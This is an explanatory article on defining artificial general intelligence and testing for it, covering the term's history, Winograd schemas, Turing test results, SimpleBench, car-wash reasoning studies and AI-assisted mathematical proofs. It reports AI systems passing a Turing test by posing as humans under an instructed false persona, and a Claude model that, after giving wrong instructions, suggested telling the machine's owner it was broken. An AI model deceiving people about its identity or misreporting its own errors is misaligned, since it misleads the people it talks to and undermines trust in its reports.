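# Artificial general intelligence as flexible reasoning with common sense, and how to tell when it has arrived

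## What the definition says and what it leaves open

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine whose thinking has roughly the range of a person's, but people use the term in several senses. Some mean a machine that could do most paid work. Others mean a machine far better than the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking, which researchers usually call superintelligence, and a few mean a conscious one. One family of definitions concerns how the machine reasons. Under these definitions, a single system is AGI when it can handle unfamiliar problems in any field, apply insight from one field to another, and avoid mistakes that a child would not make.

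A plumber reasons flexibly when working on an old house whose pipes aren't shown on any plan. Transfer is the use of something learned in one field to do something in another, as when a nurse takes over a restaurant kitchen and handles the orders as she once handled a ward. Common sense is the everyday knowledge of objects, people and situations that nearly all adults share and rarely state, for instance that a full cup spills when it tips, or that someone who has left the room cannot hear the people still in it. Most adults have enough of all three abilities that nobody needs to ask whether they always occur together. A machine can have some without the others, and this causes much of the difficulty in deciding whether AGI has arrived.

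### A protest against narrow AI

Researchers had talked about human-level AI since the early days of the field, but the term AGI came later. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland seems to have used it first, in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper on how new technologies might upset the military balance between states. He meant AI systems that were at least as complex and fast as a human brain, could "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", and could take a person's place in almost any industrial or military operation. They did not have to be conscious or work like a brain.

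The people who spread the term had not read him. In the early 2000s the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book they were editing on attempts to build broadly capable machines. Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that their working title was "Real AI", which was bound to cause offence. "Strong AI", the inventor Ray Kurzweil's term, implied that everybody else's AI was weak, and philosophers already used it for a claim about machines having minds. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but had nothing better. He dates the suggestion to 2002 or so, while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates it to 2001.

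Researchers added the word "general" because they were unhappy with the state of the field. After IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, some felt that their colleagues cared only about narrow AI, meaning programs for single tasks. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, describes the new term as an attempt to get back to the original goal. The term also helped protect researchers who worried about their reputations. Goertzel told Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, that when he helped organise a first AGI workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, he found that many AI researchers had private projects of this kind but kept quiet about them for fear of damaging their reputations.

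Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, told Scientific American that the label was "a pejorative" that sorted researchers into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time on games. She pointed out that much of the narrow work later helped the whole field advance. The history of language models partly supports her point, since these very broad systems grew out of training on a single task, predicting the next word of a text.

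The psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists, in people or machines. She argues that different problems call for different abilities, which can interfere with each other. Young children, in her example, learn quickly and flexibly but, for related reasons, plan badly. She seems right if "general" means equally good at every kind of problem, and Goertzel concedes that every real system will be better at some kinds than at others. But he needs only the weaker claim that some systems are more general than others, which Gopnik's examples don't refute.

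### Efficient cross-domain optimization

A more careful account of what "general intelligence" might mean came from Muehlhauser in MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013). He began from a survey of definitions by Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who found that most of them converge on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Muehlhauser called this ability optimization power: the power to push the world toward the outcomes the agent prefers. Then he added a condition. Suppose two agents achieve the same goals equally well, but one of them needs far more resources to do it. The thriftier agent seems the more intelligent, so he proposed to divide:

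intelligence = optimization power ÷ resources used

He calls this "efficient cross-domain optimization", a phrase he took from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. "Cross-domain" excludes the beaver, which builds dams very well but cannot build anything else. The phrase doesn't refer to consciousness or to how the machine works inside, so in principle an observer could judge from performance alone whether a machine meets the definition.

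Muehlhauser admitted that the definition is loose as a formula. Taken literally, the division could give a thermostat a high score, because it achieves very little but uses almost no resources. He suggested choosing a standard set of goals and environments, averaging an agent's success over them, and subtracting a penalty for resource use. The goals and environments would need weights, because people care more about whether an AI can do science than whether it can paint abstract art. The choice of weights would then determine much of what counts as intelligence.

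His best illustration, in MIRI's companion post *What is AGI?*, is a hypothetical "Kludge AI" that bundles the best narrow programs in existence into one product. It would be terrible at most tasks, mediocre at some and superhuman at a few. Most people are also terrible at most tasks and mediocre at some, though they aren't superhuman at any. With more hardware, many of the Kludge AI's scores would rise together, much as people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists attribute to a general factor, *g*. But a long list of skills isn't enough for general intelligence, even if the skills are correlated, because the bundle might still be unable to solve a problem its builders never thought of, or to use what its chess program has learned for anything but chess.

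People often run together breadth, skill and learning when they talk about AGI, and the Kludge AI helps to separate them. Breadth is the range of tasks a system can attempt, and skill is how well it does them. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Learning is how quickly, and from how little information, a system picks up a task it has never met. The Kludge AI can have great skill, and any amount of breadth if its builders keep adding programs, but each new field requires another program.

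Language models are a harder case. They learn new tasks from instructions and examples within a conversation, but Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only in that way or during training, and do not continue to gain and retain skills as they work. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the whole internet first. In Muehlhauser's terms, Bach is objecting to the denominator. Someone who cares mainly about breadth can accept Bach's point and still hold that the early language models were already AGI, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google does.

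### Early tests, and a sign that failed

Many experts in 2013 thought artificial general intelligence was too vague an idea to discuss. Asked when human-level AI would come, Pat Hayes, a past president of the main American AI association, replied that he did not accept the idea as meaningful. MIRI argued that researchers often make progress before they have precise definitions. Nobody had precisely defined a self-driving car, for example. It was unclear whether the term covered a car that followed a buried cable, or the Navlab car that crossed the United States in 1995 and drove itself for 98.2% of the trip. Engineers made progress without settling this because they could count accidents and measure how long a car ran without help.

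The comparison works well as a defence of doing research, but less well for deciding when AGI has arrived, since anyone who wants to name the year of the first self-driving car has to decide whether 98.2% is enough. That takes an operational definition, which states what observation would show that the thing is present. MIRI listed four candidates for AGI, including a version of the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for human in conversation, and the "employment test" of the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, which machines would pass if they could do the jobs that people do. Muehlhauser liked the employment test best.

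The other two tests came from Goertzel. He and his colleagues based the coffee test on a remark by the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. In it, a robot enters an ordinary American house and makes a cup of coffee. It has to find the machine, work out what the buttons do and find the coffee in the cupboards.

In the robot college student test, a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and gets a degree. A robot that had not already read the textbooks would have to spend years learning new subjects.

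Tests like these look convincing until a machine passes one, and chess is the standard example. In 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues, among the founders of AI, called chess the intellectual game par excellence and wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". As late as 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace of" machine ultra-intelligence. Deep Blue later won by examining hundreds of millions of moves a second, but it could only play chess.

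The mistake was to apply an inference about people to machines. A person who plays chess at that level usually has memory, patience and planning skills that are useful elsewhere, so their chess is good evidence of those broader abilities. A machine can reach the same level with methods that don't help it do anything else. Mitchell makes the same point to Scientific American about the bar exam and other human tests that companies now give to language models, saying that a machine's score does not support the same conclusions as a person's.

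A less charitable reading is that AI researchers move the boundary whenever a machine reaches it. Musser writes that the field used to do this, after chess, Go and chatbots. The charge is not quite fair for chess, because Newell and his colleagues had warned in the same paper, long before any machine played well, of a possible trick that was to thought what the wheel is to the leg. A device built on it, they said, could play excellent chess and teach us little about human thinking. They saw no sign of such a trick at the time.

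### Five choices behind every test

In September 2026, after executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had said that AGI was here, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* reviewed the tests researchers have proposed over the decades and found none that is generally accepted. One reason is that the definition of AGI as flexible reasoning with common sense does not specify how to test for it. Anyone who builds a test must also choose which abilities count, which humans to use as the comparison, how to combine the scores, where to set the threshold, and which aids to allow.

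Whether a system passes the coffee test depends on which abilities count. The test requires physical skill as well as judgment, and someone who thinks of intelligence as mental will want to leave out the physical part. People on the forum LessWrong tried that in *can claude teach me to make coffee* (2025), with a human carrying out a language model's instructions. One tester's Claude model kept naming the wrong button, then advised telling the espresso machine's owner that it was broken. Another tester found that Gemini 3 Pro Preview made no real mistakes. So a 2025 model could pass the test when a human did the physical work, though it could not even begin the original version. According to Mitchell, common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks once it became clear that robots would keep struggling with them. That may have been premature. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate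 test for humanoid robots* reports that the roboticist Benjie Holson devised a set of household challenges because he believed home robots were 15 years away, and robots beat them within months.

"Human level" is also vague until someone specifies which humans. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. A sample of specialists, each tested in their own field, would set a far higher bar that no individual could clear. In MIRI's discussion of a vocational exam for every economically important job, Muehlhauser doubted that any single human could pass them all.

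The method of combining scores matters most for systems that are far above people in some areas and below them in others. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and place a system on the human distribution for each. Suppose a system outscores 99% of people on nine faculties and 20% of people on the tenth. Its average, about the 91st percentile, seems like a clear pass, but it fails if it must reach the human median on every faculty. The average hides the weak faculty, which is the kind of gap that common sense is supposed to fill. Burnell and colleagues lean toward the stricter view because they expect that a serious weakness in even one faculty will probably leave a system unable to do some things that most people can do.

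The definition also leaves open how capable a system must be, even if it has no weak spots. The profiles Burnell and colleagues describe include one above the median on all ten faculties and one at the 99th percentile on all ten. A system at the 60th percentile on every faculty would meet the lower standard but fall far short of the higher one. The lower standard fits the phrase "as capable as a person", while the higher one is closer to what people have in mind when they expect AGI to transform science. Nothing in the idea of general intelligence favours either standard.

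Finally, the definition leaves open which aids a system may use. A language model needs software around it, called a harness, to feed it observations, keep its notes and carry out its actions, and the choice of harness can determine the result. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that come without instructions, when it ran in the standard harness of the organisation behind the test. The AGI Society reports that it scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will actually use. They acknowledge that a person does not obviously become more intelligent by picking up a calculator, and that a memory test measures something else once the system can search the web. At a minimum, they would give the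 humans in the comparison the same tools. That condition arguably favours the higher ARC-AGI-3 score, since people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The lower score is easier to compare with other models' scores, because the standard harness is the same for every company's model.

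## Tests of common sense: the Turing test, Winograd schemas and their successors

AI researchers wanted to give machines common sense long before they had a way to test for it. In December 1958, at a conference in Teddington, England, John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, proposed a program called the advice taker. It would store its knowledge as sentences in a formal language, deduce new sentences from them, and carry out any instruction it deduced. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960) gives the example of someone sitting at a desk at home who wants to get to the airport. From facts about where the desk, the car and the airport are, the program should deduce that the person must walk to the car and then drive.

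McCarthy had to write out those facts himself, and a program that could cope with ordinary life would need millions more. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to supply them. The staff of his Cyc project typed in everyday knowledge rule by rule, for instance that people stop buying things once they die. By 2017 Cyc held about 24 million rules and assertions, after well over a thousand person-years of work. Lenat had hoped Cyc would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading, but it never did.

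Language models later learned much of the same knowledge from text, without anyone writing it down as rules. This made it harder to check what a machine knows. Anyone with access to Cyc could look up whether it contained a particular fact, but a language model has no list of facts to search, so researchers have to judge its common sense from its answers.

### Deception in the Turing test

The oldest test for judging a machine by its answers is the one Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. Turing thought the question of whether machines can think was too vague to argue about, and wanted to replace it with something observable. The interrogator may bring up any subject, so in principle a few everyday questions should expose a machine without common sense.

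Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, agreed with Turing that intelligence should be judged by behaviour but disliked his imitation game. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, he, Davis and Morgenstern objected that a machine can win only by deceiving someone. If the interrogator asks how tall it is, the machine must invent a body or dodge the question. Dodging works well because people forgive a great deal in conversation. ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, convinced some users mainly by encouraging them to keep talking. The programs that did well in the Loebner competition, a yearly Turing test with five-minute chats, joked and played with words but rarely answered directly.

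In 2014, Eugene Goostman, a chatbot with the persona of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled 30% of the judges at another event. According to the website Commonsense Reasoning, this drew more attention to alternatives to the Turing test, one of which Levesque had already proposed.

### The trophy and the suitcase

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one or two words and contain a pronoun that refers to something different in each. Levesque named it after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who had used such a pair in his 1972 thesis. In the best-known example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big," the machine has to say what is too big. The answer is the trophy, but if "small" replaces "big", the answer becomes the suitcase.

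To get both versions right, a reader needs to know that an object fits inside a container only if it is smaller than the container. When it doesn't fit, either the object is too big or the container is too small. Neither version states this, and most readers don't notice they have used it.

A program without this knowledge might always choose the noun nearest the pronoun. It would answer "suitcase" both times and be right only about the "small" version. Any rule that ignores the changed word gets exactly one of the two versions right. Because the examiners pick one version of each pair at random, such a rule will average 50%.

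The program could also count which noun appears more often near the changed word in a large collection of text. That would work if writers tended to put "big" near trophies and "small" near suitcases, but the two words occur in much the same contexts, so the counts give the program no reason to change its answer. Levesque and colleagues concluded that access to a large body of text probably would not help much. They also rejected pairs that counting could solve, such as one about women who stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant or carcinogenic. A program can solve that pair without reading the rest of the sentence.

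Their argument is sound for programs that count neighbouring words but weaker for a language model, which estimates how likely a word is given everything before it. Such a model can learn from many sentences about shoes, sofas and parcels that when something doesn't fit, the thing going in is too big. It is hard to say whether this is a statistical trick or knowledge about containers, and testing the model on a schema cannot settle it.

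### From 58% to 90% in three years

The Winograd Schema Challenge ran as a contest only once, in 2016. Good schemas are hard to write (Davis managed about three an hour), so for the first round the organisers used 60 looser pronoun problems, like those found in novels and newspapers. The best of the six systems entered scored 58%. Most of the others relied on hand-written knowledge of the published examples and did no better than guessing on new ones. New York University's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, a web page about the contest, records that nobody won a prize and that the second round never took place.

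Three years later, in 2019, the best score on the standard set of 273 schema sentences rose from 72.5% in May to 90.1% in November. People get about 95%. Both scores came from language models that researchers had trained further on similar problems.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reviews how the test was beaten. Vid Kocijan had built the 72.5% system as a graduate student, much as the computer scientist Ed Hovy had expected in 2011, when he said that a smart student with enough resources could probably crack the test. Davis and a co-author, Morgenstern, had helped to design the test, and they had believed that a system able to solve the schemas would know a great deal more. The paper's conclusion that solving them is "not a surrogate for the ability to do commonsense reasoning" is therefore partly an admission that the two had made the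 same mistake people had made about chess.

Another fault is that 37 of the 273 sentences can be solved by simple association, as when a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. This doesn't explain much of the rise, because a system that got all 37 right and guessed on the rest would score about 57%.

Contamination is a more serious worry, because the schemas had been on the web for years. Elazar and colleagues, whose 2021 analysis the survey quotes, attributed the high scores to leakage from training data, leftover clues in the items and lenient scoring. When they corrected for these, the models' scores dropped significantly. This is good evidence that 90% overstated what the models of that period could do, but much weaker evidence about the far larger models that followed.

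The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted this in February 2011, when he wrote to Davis that the challenge would attract clever engineers who would find tricks for one narrow kind of sentence without making any progress on understanding. No system was doing well on the challenge at the time, so he was not raising the standard in response to a success.

### Filtering out the easy items

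Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues released WinoGrande in 2019 to address concerns that the original set was too small and contained giveaways. Paid online workers wrote about 44,000 pronoun problems. The researchers then used a language model to represent each problem as numbers, trained many simple classifiers on random portions of the set, and discarded problems that the classifiers solved too often. This was meant to catch associations that a human editor would miss.

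HellaSwag, published the same year by Rowan Zellers and colleagues, applied a similar idea to everyday events. Each item describes the start of a scene, such as someone washing a dog, and offers four possible endings. One model wrote the false endings, another tried to tell them from the true one, and the researchers replaced those it spotted easily. People scored about 95% on the finished test, and the best model of the time scored about 47%.

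In March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag and 87.5% on WinoGrande, where people score 94%. The filters used to build these tests remove whatever is easy for one particular model, but a later model may find other clues or may understand the scene. The filtered sets also contained many bad items, so the last few percentage points are hard to interpret. Kocijan and colleagues write that WinoGrande's problems often fail Levesque's conditions, and the data company Surge AI found errors in 36% of the HellaSwag items it checked in 2022. A well-known forecasting question about the date of AGI still includes a high Winograd or WinoGrande score among its conditions.

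The general pattern has continued. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes tests that should have lasted for years reaching saturation within months.

### Passing for human

Language models have also passed the Turing test, which Levesque wanted to replace. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, report experiments that they first made public in 2025. In each game, an interrogator used a split screen to chat with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. The participants were 126 students and 158 paid online workers, who took turns as interrogators and as the human witnesses. The analysis covers 1,023 games.

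| System | Games in which the interrogator took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without persona | 21% |

Guessing would give 50%, so interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than the real person. The persona was a set of instructions to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Models given only some background information and the goal of convincing the interrogator did much worse. In a later round with longer, 15-minute games, GPT-5 with the persona still reached 59%. One criterion for AGI that MIRI listed in 2013 is more demanding, because it requires a machine to fool half the judges for 30 minutes and also interpret sound and images.

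These results support Levesque's complaint about deception, since giving GPT-4.5 a false identity roughly doubled its success rate. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human-like but are less able to work out what that would take. Jones and Bergen reply in their paper that every AI system needs some instructions, and that simple tricks are not enough when a model has to seem more human than the actual person in the other window.

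That seems a fair defence of the claim that the models passed. But the result isn't evidence of common sense, because few interrogators looked for it. They made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. Not knowing something was among the more reliable signs that a witness was human. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test now measures humanlikeness more than intelligence. When the AGI Society reviewed the evidence on GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the only Turing test results it could cite were from earlier GPT models.

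### Trick questions and the car wash

SimpleBench has 213 multiple-choice questions intended to be easy for people but which language models get wrong. They cover space and time, social situations and misleading wording. According to *SimpleBench*, a description of the method by the research group Epoch AI, each model answers every question five times and its score is the average. Nine people without special training scored 83.7%.

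On SimpleBench, OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, scored 41.7%, and by November 2025 the leaderboard listed Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 76.4%. Mikhail Doroshenko, who tracks benchmark records in a newsletter, noted in June 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead with 81.9%. *SimpleBench* (2026), a record of the leaderboard on 8 September by the browser company Tabbit, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%. The title of SimpleBench's own introduction, *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, is now out of date.

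The models' September scores are better described as level with people's than as above them. Nine participants each answered 25 questions, and if those 225 answers were independent, chance alone could move the human score by about five points in either direction, while the models lead by less than three. The questions also may not test common sense, since these adults missed about one in six. SimpleBench probably measures alertness to traps in part, and a model could improve at that without learning anything new about objects or people.

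A group of studies from 2026 examined much more closely a single question, whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. The question resembles the airport problem that McCarthy set in 1958. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) found that Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini all recommended walking.

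*The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested whether this is a systematic error. For seven models, it measured how much more probable "walk" was than "drive" as the answer for a trip to a car wash, at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. It did the same for trips to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. Distance is irrelevant for the car wash, so a model that accounts for the purpose of the trip should produce a flat line, but none did. Mentioning a car wash only shifted the whole curve toward driving by a roughly constant amount. At 100 metres, six of the seven models favoured walking however the researchers phrased the question. Hiding the distance moved every model toward driving.

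So the models did take the car wash into account, but they weighed it against the distance when it should have settled the matter. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this salience bias, meaning that a stated number crowds out an unstated requirement. In one of its examples, a chatbot gave difficulty walking as the only reason to drive. However, the curves come from a severe setting, in which the models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

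The mistake was also easy to correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended driving in 20 attempts at the question alone. When Jo told it to describe the situation and the task before choosing an action, it was right 85% of the time. Giving it details about the car, including where it was parked, raised the score to only 30%. Evidently the model had already learned that a car has to be at the car wash, and it used that fact once it had to state the goal.

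But the instruction worked less well inside longer prompts. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was right all 100 times when it received only that instruction. Placing the instruction inside longer prompts from a working product lowered the score to 30% with one prompt and to zero with another. With the prompt that scored 30%, five of the 20 answers mentioned that the car had to be there but still did not recommend driving.

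### Acquired, or measured by substitutes

One reading of this history is that language models have gradually acquired common sense, mostly from text. The best argument for this reading is the variety of the tests. Different groups wrote them in different formats, about luggage, ungrateful relatives, household chores and social blunders, and models went from near chance to human level or close to it on one after another. If the models were relying on tricks, they would have needed a new one for each test. Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation for SimpleBench, whose author initially kept the questions private to prevent contamination.

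On the other reading, each test measured a substitute for common sense, and models learned the substitute. Hofstadter's warning and the fall in corrected Winograd scores support this for the models of 2019. The car-wash results support it less than they appear to, because they involve weaker models than the ones that led SimpleBench in September 2026 and so don't conflict with those models' scores. A weakness of this reading is that anyone can call a test a substitute once a machine has passed it, so sceptics need to name in advance a result that would change their minds.

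The car-wash studies fit neither reading neatly. The models had the relevant fact but often failed to use it unless someone steered them toward it. That is a partial lack of common sense, since a person who needs reminding that the car must come along is missing something. It is a smaller lack than not knowing what a car wash is for, and better reasoning habits might remove it.

New questions would help to separate the two readings, provided that they are drawn from ordinary life. Models look better than they are on questions that have been public for years, and worse on questions chosen because models fail them. Davis wrote 60 schemas in 2015 and, as of the 2022 survey, had never published them. A model that had merely absorbed the public schemas should do noticeably worse on his unpublished ones.

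Researchers could also test the same fact in several forms. A model with common sense about containers should resolve the pronoun, explain its choice, and pick a large enough suitcase when shopping for someone as an agent. Charles Ortiz, another AI researcher, suggested in 2013 that Winograd contestants should have to explain their answers, and Kocijan and colleagues report that models with the right answer often could not pick out the right explanation. If success depends on the form of the question, that supports the view that models have learned only a substitute for common sense. The distance experiment is worth repeating with the newest models, with time to reason, and with people answering the same questions, since people fall for traps too. If the models' errors were as rare as people's and no longer depended on the irrelevant number, it would be hard to argue that the models had learned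 only a substitute.

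## Combining ideas from different fields

Common sense is knowledge that nearly everyone has. To meet the definition of AGI, a machine must also combine pieces of knowledge that one person rarely has together. A medical discovery from 1986 is a good example.

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed a possible treatment for Raynaud's syndrome by combining two sets of medical papers. He was not a doctor and did no experiments. The first set reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and makes platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, less likely to clump. For instance, von Schacky and Weber found that one of the main fatty acids in fish oil made platelets less responsive. The second set dealt with Raynaud's syndrome, in which small blood vessels close in the cold and the fingers turn white and numb. Patients tended to have more viscous blood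 than other people, and their platelets clumped more easily. Swanson therefore suggested that fish oil might help them. He could find nobody who had published the idea, and researchers on one topic hardly ever cited those on the other.

Three years later, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reported a double-blind trial in which 32 patients took either fish oil or olive oil. Fish oil delayed attacks in patients who had Raynaud's on its own, but not in those who had it as part of another disease.

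### From A to B to C

Swanson reasoned that if A (fish oil) changes B (the blood), and B plays a part in C (Raynaud's), then A might affect C. Both links were already in print, and only the conclusion was missing. The conclusion was still a guess that had to be tested in a trial, because B might accompany C without causing it, or A might change B too little to matter.

The pattern is easy to follow once someone has picked A and C, but picking them is hard. Among n topics there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a million topics give about 500 billion pairs. An expert who spent one minute on each would need about 950,000 years. Looking only at pairs that share a B helps, but can still leave many candidates. If each topic has published links to 200 others, two steps from a single disease can reach 40,000 topics, many of them through something as common as inflammation. Swanson later linked magnesium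 with migraine in the same way, and he and a colleague wrote software to shorten the lists, but a person still had to judge what was left.

### Why hadn't language models done it?

Language models are trained on both literatures, though hardly any doctor had read both. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked one of his guests why models that had memorised nearly all of human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He said a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a cure in that. The economist Alex Tabarrok quotes the question in full in *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025), a post on Marginal Revolution. In 2023 Tabarrok had joked that the models probably had made such connections but nobody had asked them. By 2025 he was less sure, and Patel reported that nobody had given a good answer.

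One reply is that people rarely combine facts from different fields either. Most adults know thousands of facts that they have never considered together, because knowing two facts doesn't mean thinking of both at the same moment. No one knows the whole medical literature, so Patel's claim about what a person who did would notice is a guess. This is a fair objection to his comparison, but it doesn't solve the puzzle, because tens of millions of people had used language models seriously since late 2022, and even a very low rate of discovery should have produced a few examples.

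Another reply is that language models cannot have new ideas at all. Goedecke, a software engineer, was not convinced, because such arguments tend to treat human inspiration as supernatural. He also considered whether models were held back by their inability to do physical experiments, but noted that this would not explain their lack of progress in mathematics, which requires none. He thought the obstacle might be engineering, because companies had built elaborate software to help models write code, but nobody had built the equivalent for having ideas.

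In *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), the essayist Gwern sketched what such software might do. People keep thinking when they have no task, and they sometimes have an idea about something they last considered years ago. A language model computes only when prompted and doesn't learn from what it has just worked out. Gwern knew of no person with that kind of amnesia who had produced a major new idea.

Gwern's remedy is a loop that runs in the background:

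1. The software draws two concepts at random from a store.
2. A model looks for a connection between them that isn't obvious, such as an analogy or a testable hypothesis.
3. A second model, acting as critic, scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Anything good goes back into the store, where later draws can pair it with something else.

The last step turns a successful pair into a single item, so the loop never has to try three or four concepts at once. The loop is still expensive, because nearly all pairs are worthless and it can't safely skip the unpromising ones when the most far-fetched may be the most valuable. Gwern guessed that the extra cost might be as much as 20 times that of ordinary use, which few customers would pay for an occasional insight.

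The critic seems to be the weak part of the plan. It relies on the fact that judging an idea is often easier than having it, as with puns. But a model can score a medical hypothesis 9 out of 10 for usefulness without anyone having tested it on patients, and a loop that runs for long enough will find ideas that score well whether or not they are good. Gwern recognised this danger and suggested that outside checks might be necessary; mathematics already had one.

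### Two proofs from 2026

In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao told Patel that his field values problems like the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians were fairly sure a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between two areas that nobody had connected before. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes the remark, which is useful because Tao made it before any machine had come close to a proof.

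OpenAI's models were the first to prove another famous conjecture, the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. A wave can focus very sharply, but according to the conjecture it cannot stay that way for long, so the focusing at a typical moment is far milder than at the worst moment. Guth, Wang and Zhang had already proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI obtained a proof for every dimension on 18 October 2026, and a day later it had a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step. The key was a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI Announces Three Major Scientific Breakthroughs* (Yang, 2026).

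*OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture* (2026) explains the proof to specialists in harmonic analysis, the study of how functions break up into waves. Along with the expected papers, it cites several on Monge–Ampère equations and plurisubharmonic functions, which come from geometry and from complex analysis in several variables. These citations suggest that the proof borrows a method from another field, although a list of references cannot show how much of the proof depends on it.

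People had posed the problem and built the theory around it, and much of the remaining human work came after the proof. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data", and the company asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

More is known about who did what in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says where the zeta function equals zero, and this determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of about 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with the company's model Claude. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files passed and that a second, independently written checker also found no errors.

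The argument grew out of an analogy with a version of the hypothesis that mathematicians had long ago proved for curves over finite number systems. Sergei Stepanov's proof builds an auxiliary function that equals zero many times over at every point on the curve. The function can have only a limited number of zeros in total, which limits the number of points on the curve. Mathematicians make a function equal zero many times over at a point by controlling its derivatives there, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative.

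Alpöge and Claude replaced Stepanov's repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts, which come from a different part of mathematics. A theta lift turns one automorphic form, a function with a great deal of symmetry, into another. Each lift in the chain imitates one more repetition of a zero. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes the remaining steps. The chain, together with tools from algebraic number theory, gives an upper bound on certain sums over the primes, and fairly standard analysis then shows that a zero of the zeta function in the wrong place would violate this bound.

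Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote that on very early analysis the proof appears to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a set of theorems and conjectures that connects number theory to automorphic forms. So far mathematicians have not found a new type of mathematics in the proof, which leaves Tao's other possibility, a new connection. The proof fits that description, although the Langlands program has been connecting several of these areas for half a century. The link that looks new is between Stepanov's method and the chain of lifts.

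Alpöge chose the problem, and he says the first connection was largely his. He had seen two quite different ideas work together in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude toward the part of the real problem that resembled it. Claude then made dozens of suggestions, including that the chain should be about √X lifts long for a sum over numbers up to X. Alpöge says he has little mastery of the more advanced automorphic forms in the argument, so Claude was developing his analogy in a field he did not know well.

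A smaller result from August 2026 needed less steering. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) is an annotated transcript of one copy of Claude working for three and a half hours on the zeros of the zeta function. Another copy had instructed it to develop a particular idea. The first copy found that the idea did not work, then used the same mathematical object in a way the instructions had not suggested. Anthropic describes the result as an unintended by-product of the original request, and two of its mathematicians then worked out how it related to earlier research. This resembles Goedecke's engineering more than Gwern's daydreaming, because a person had set a goal and the software let copies of a model divide up the search.

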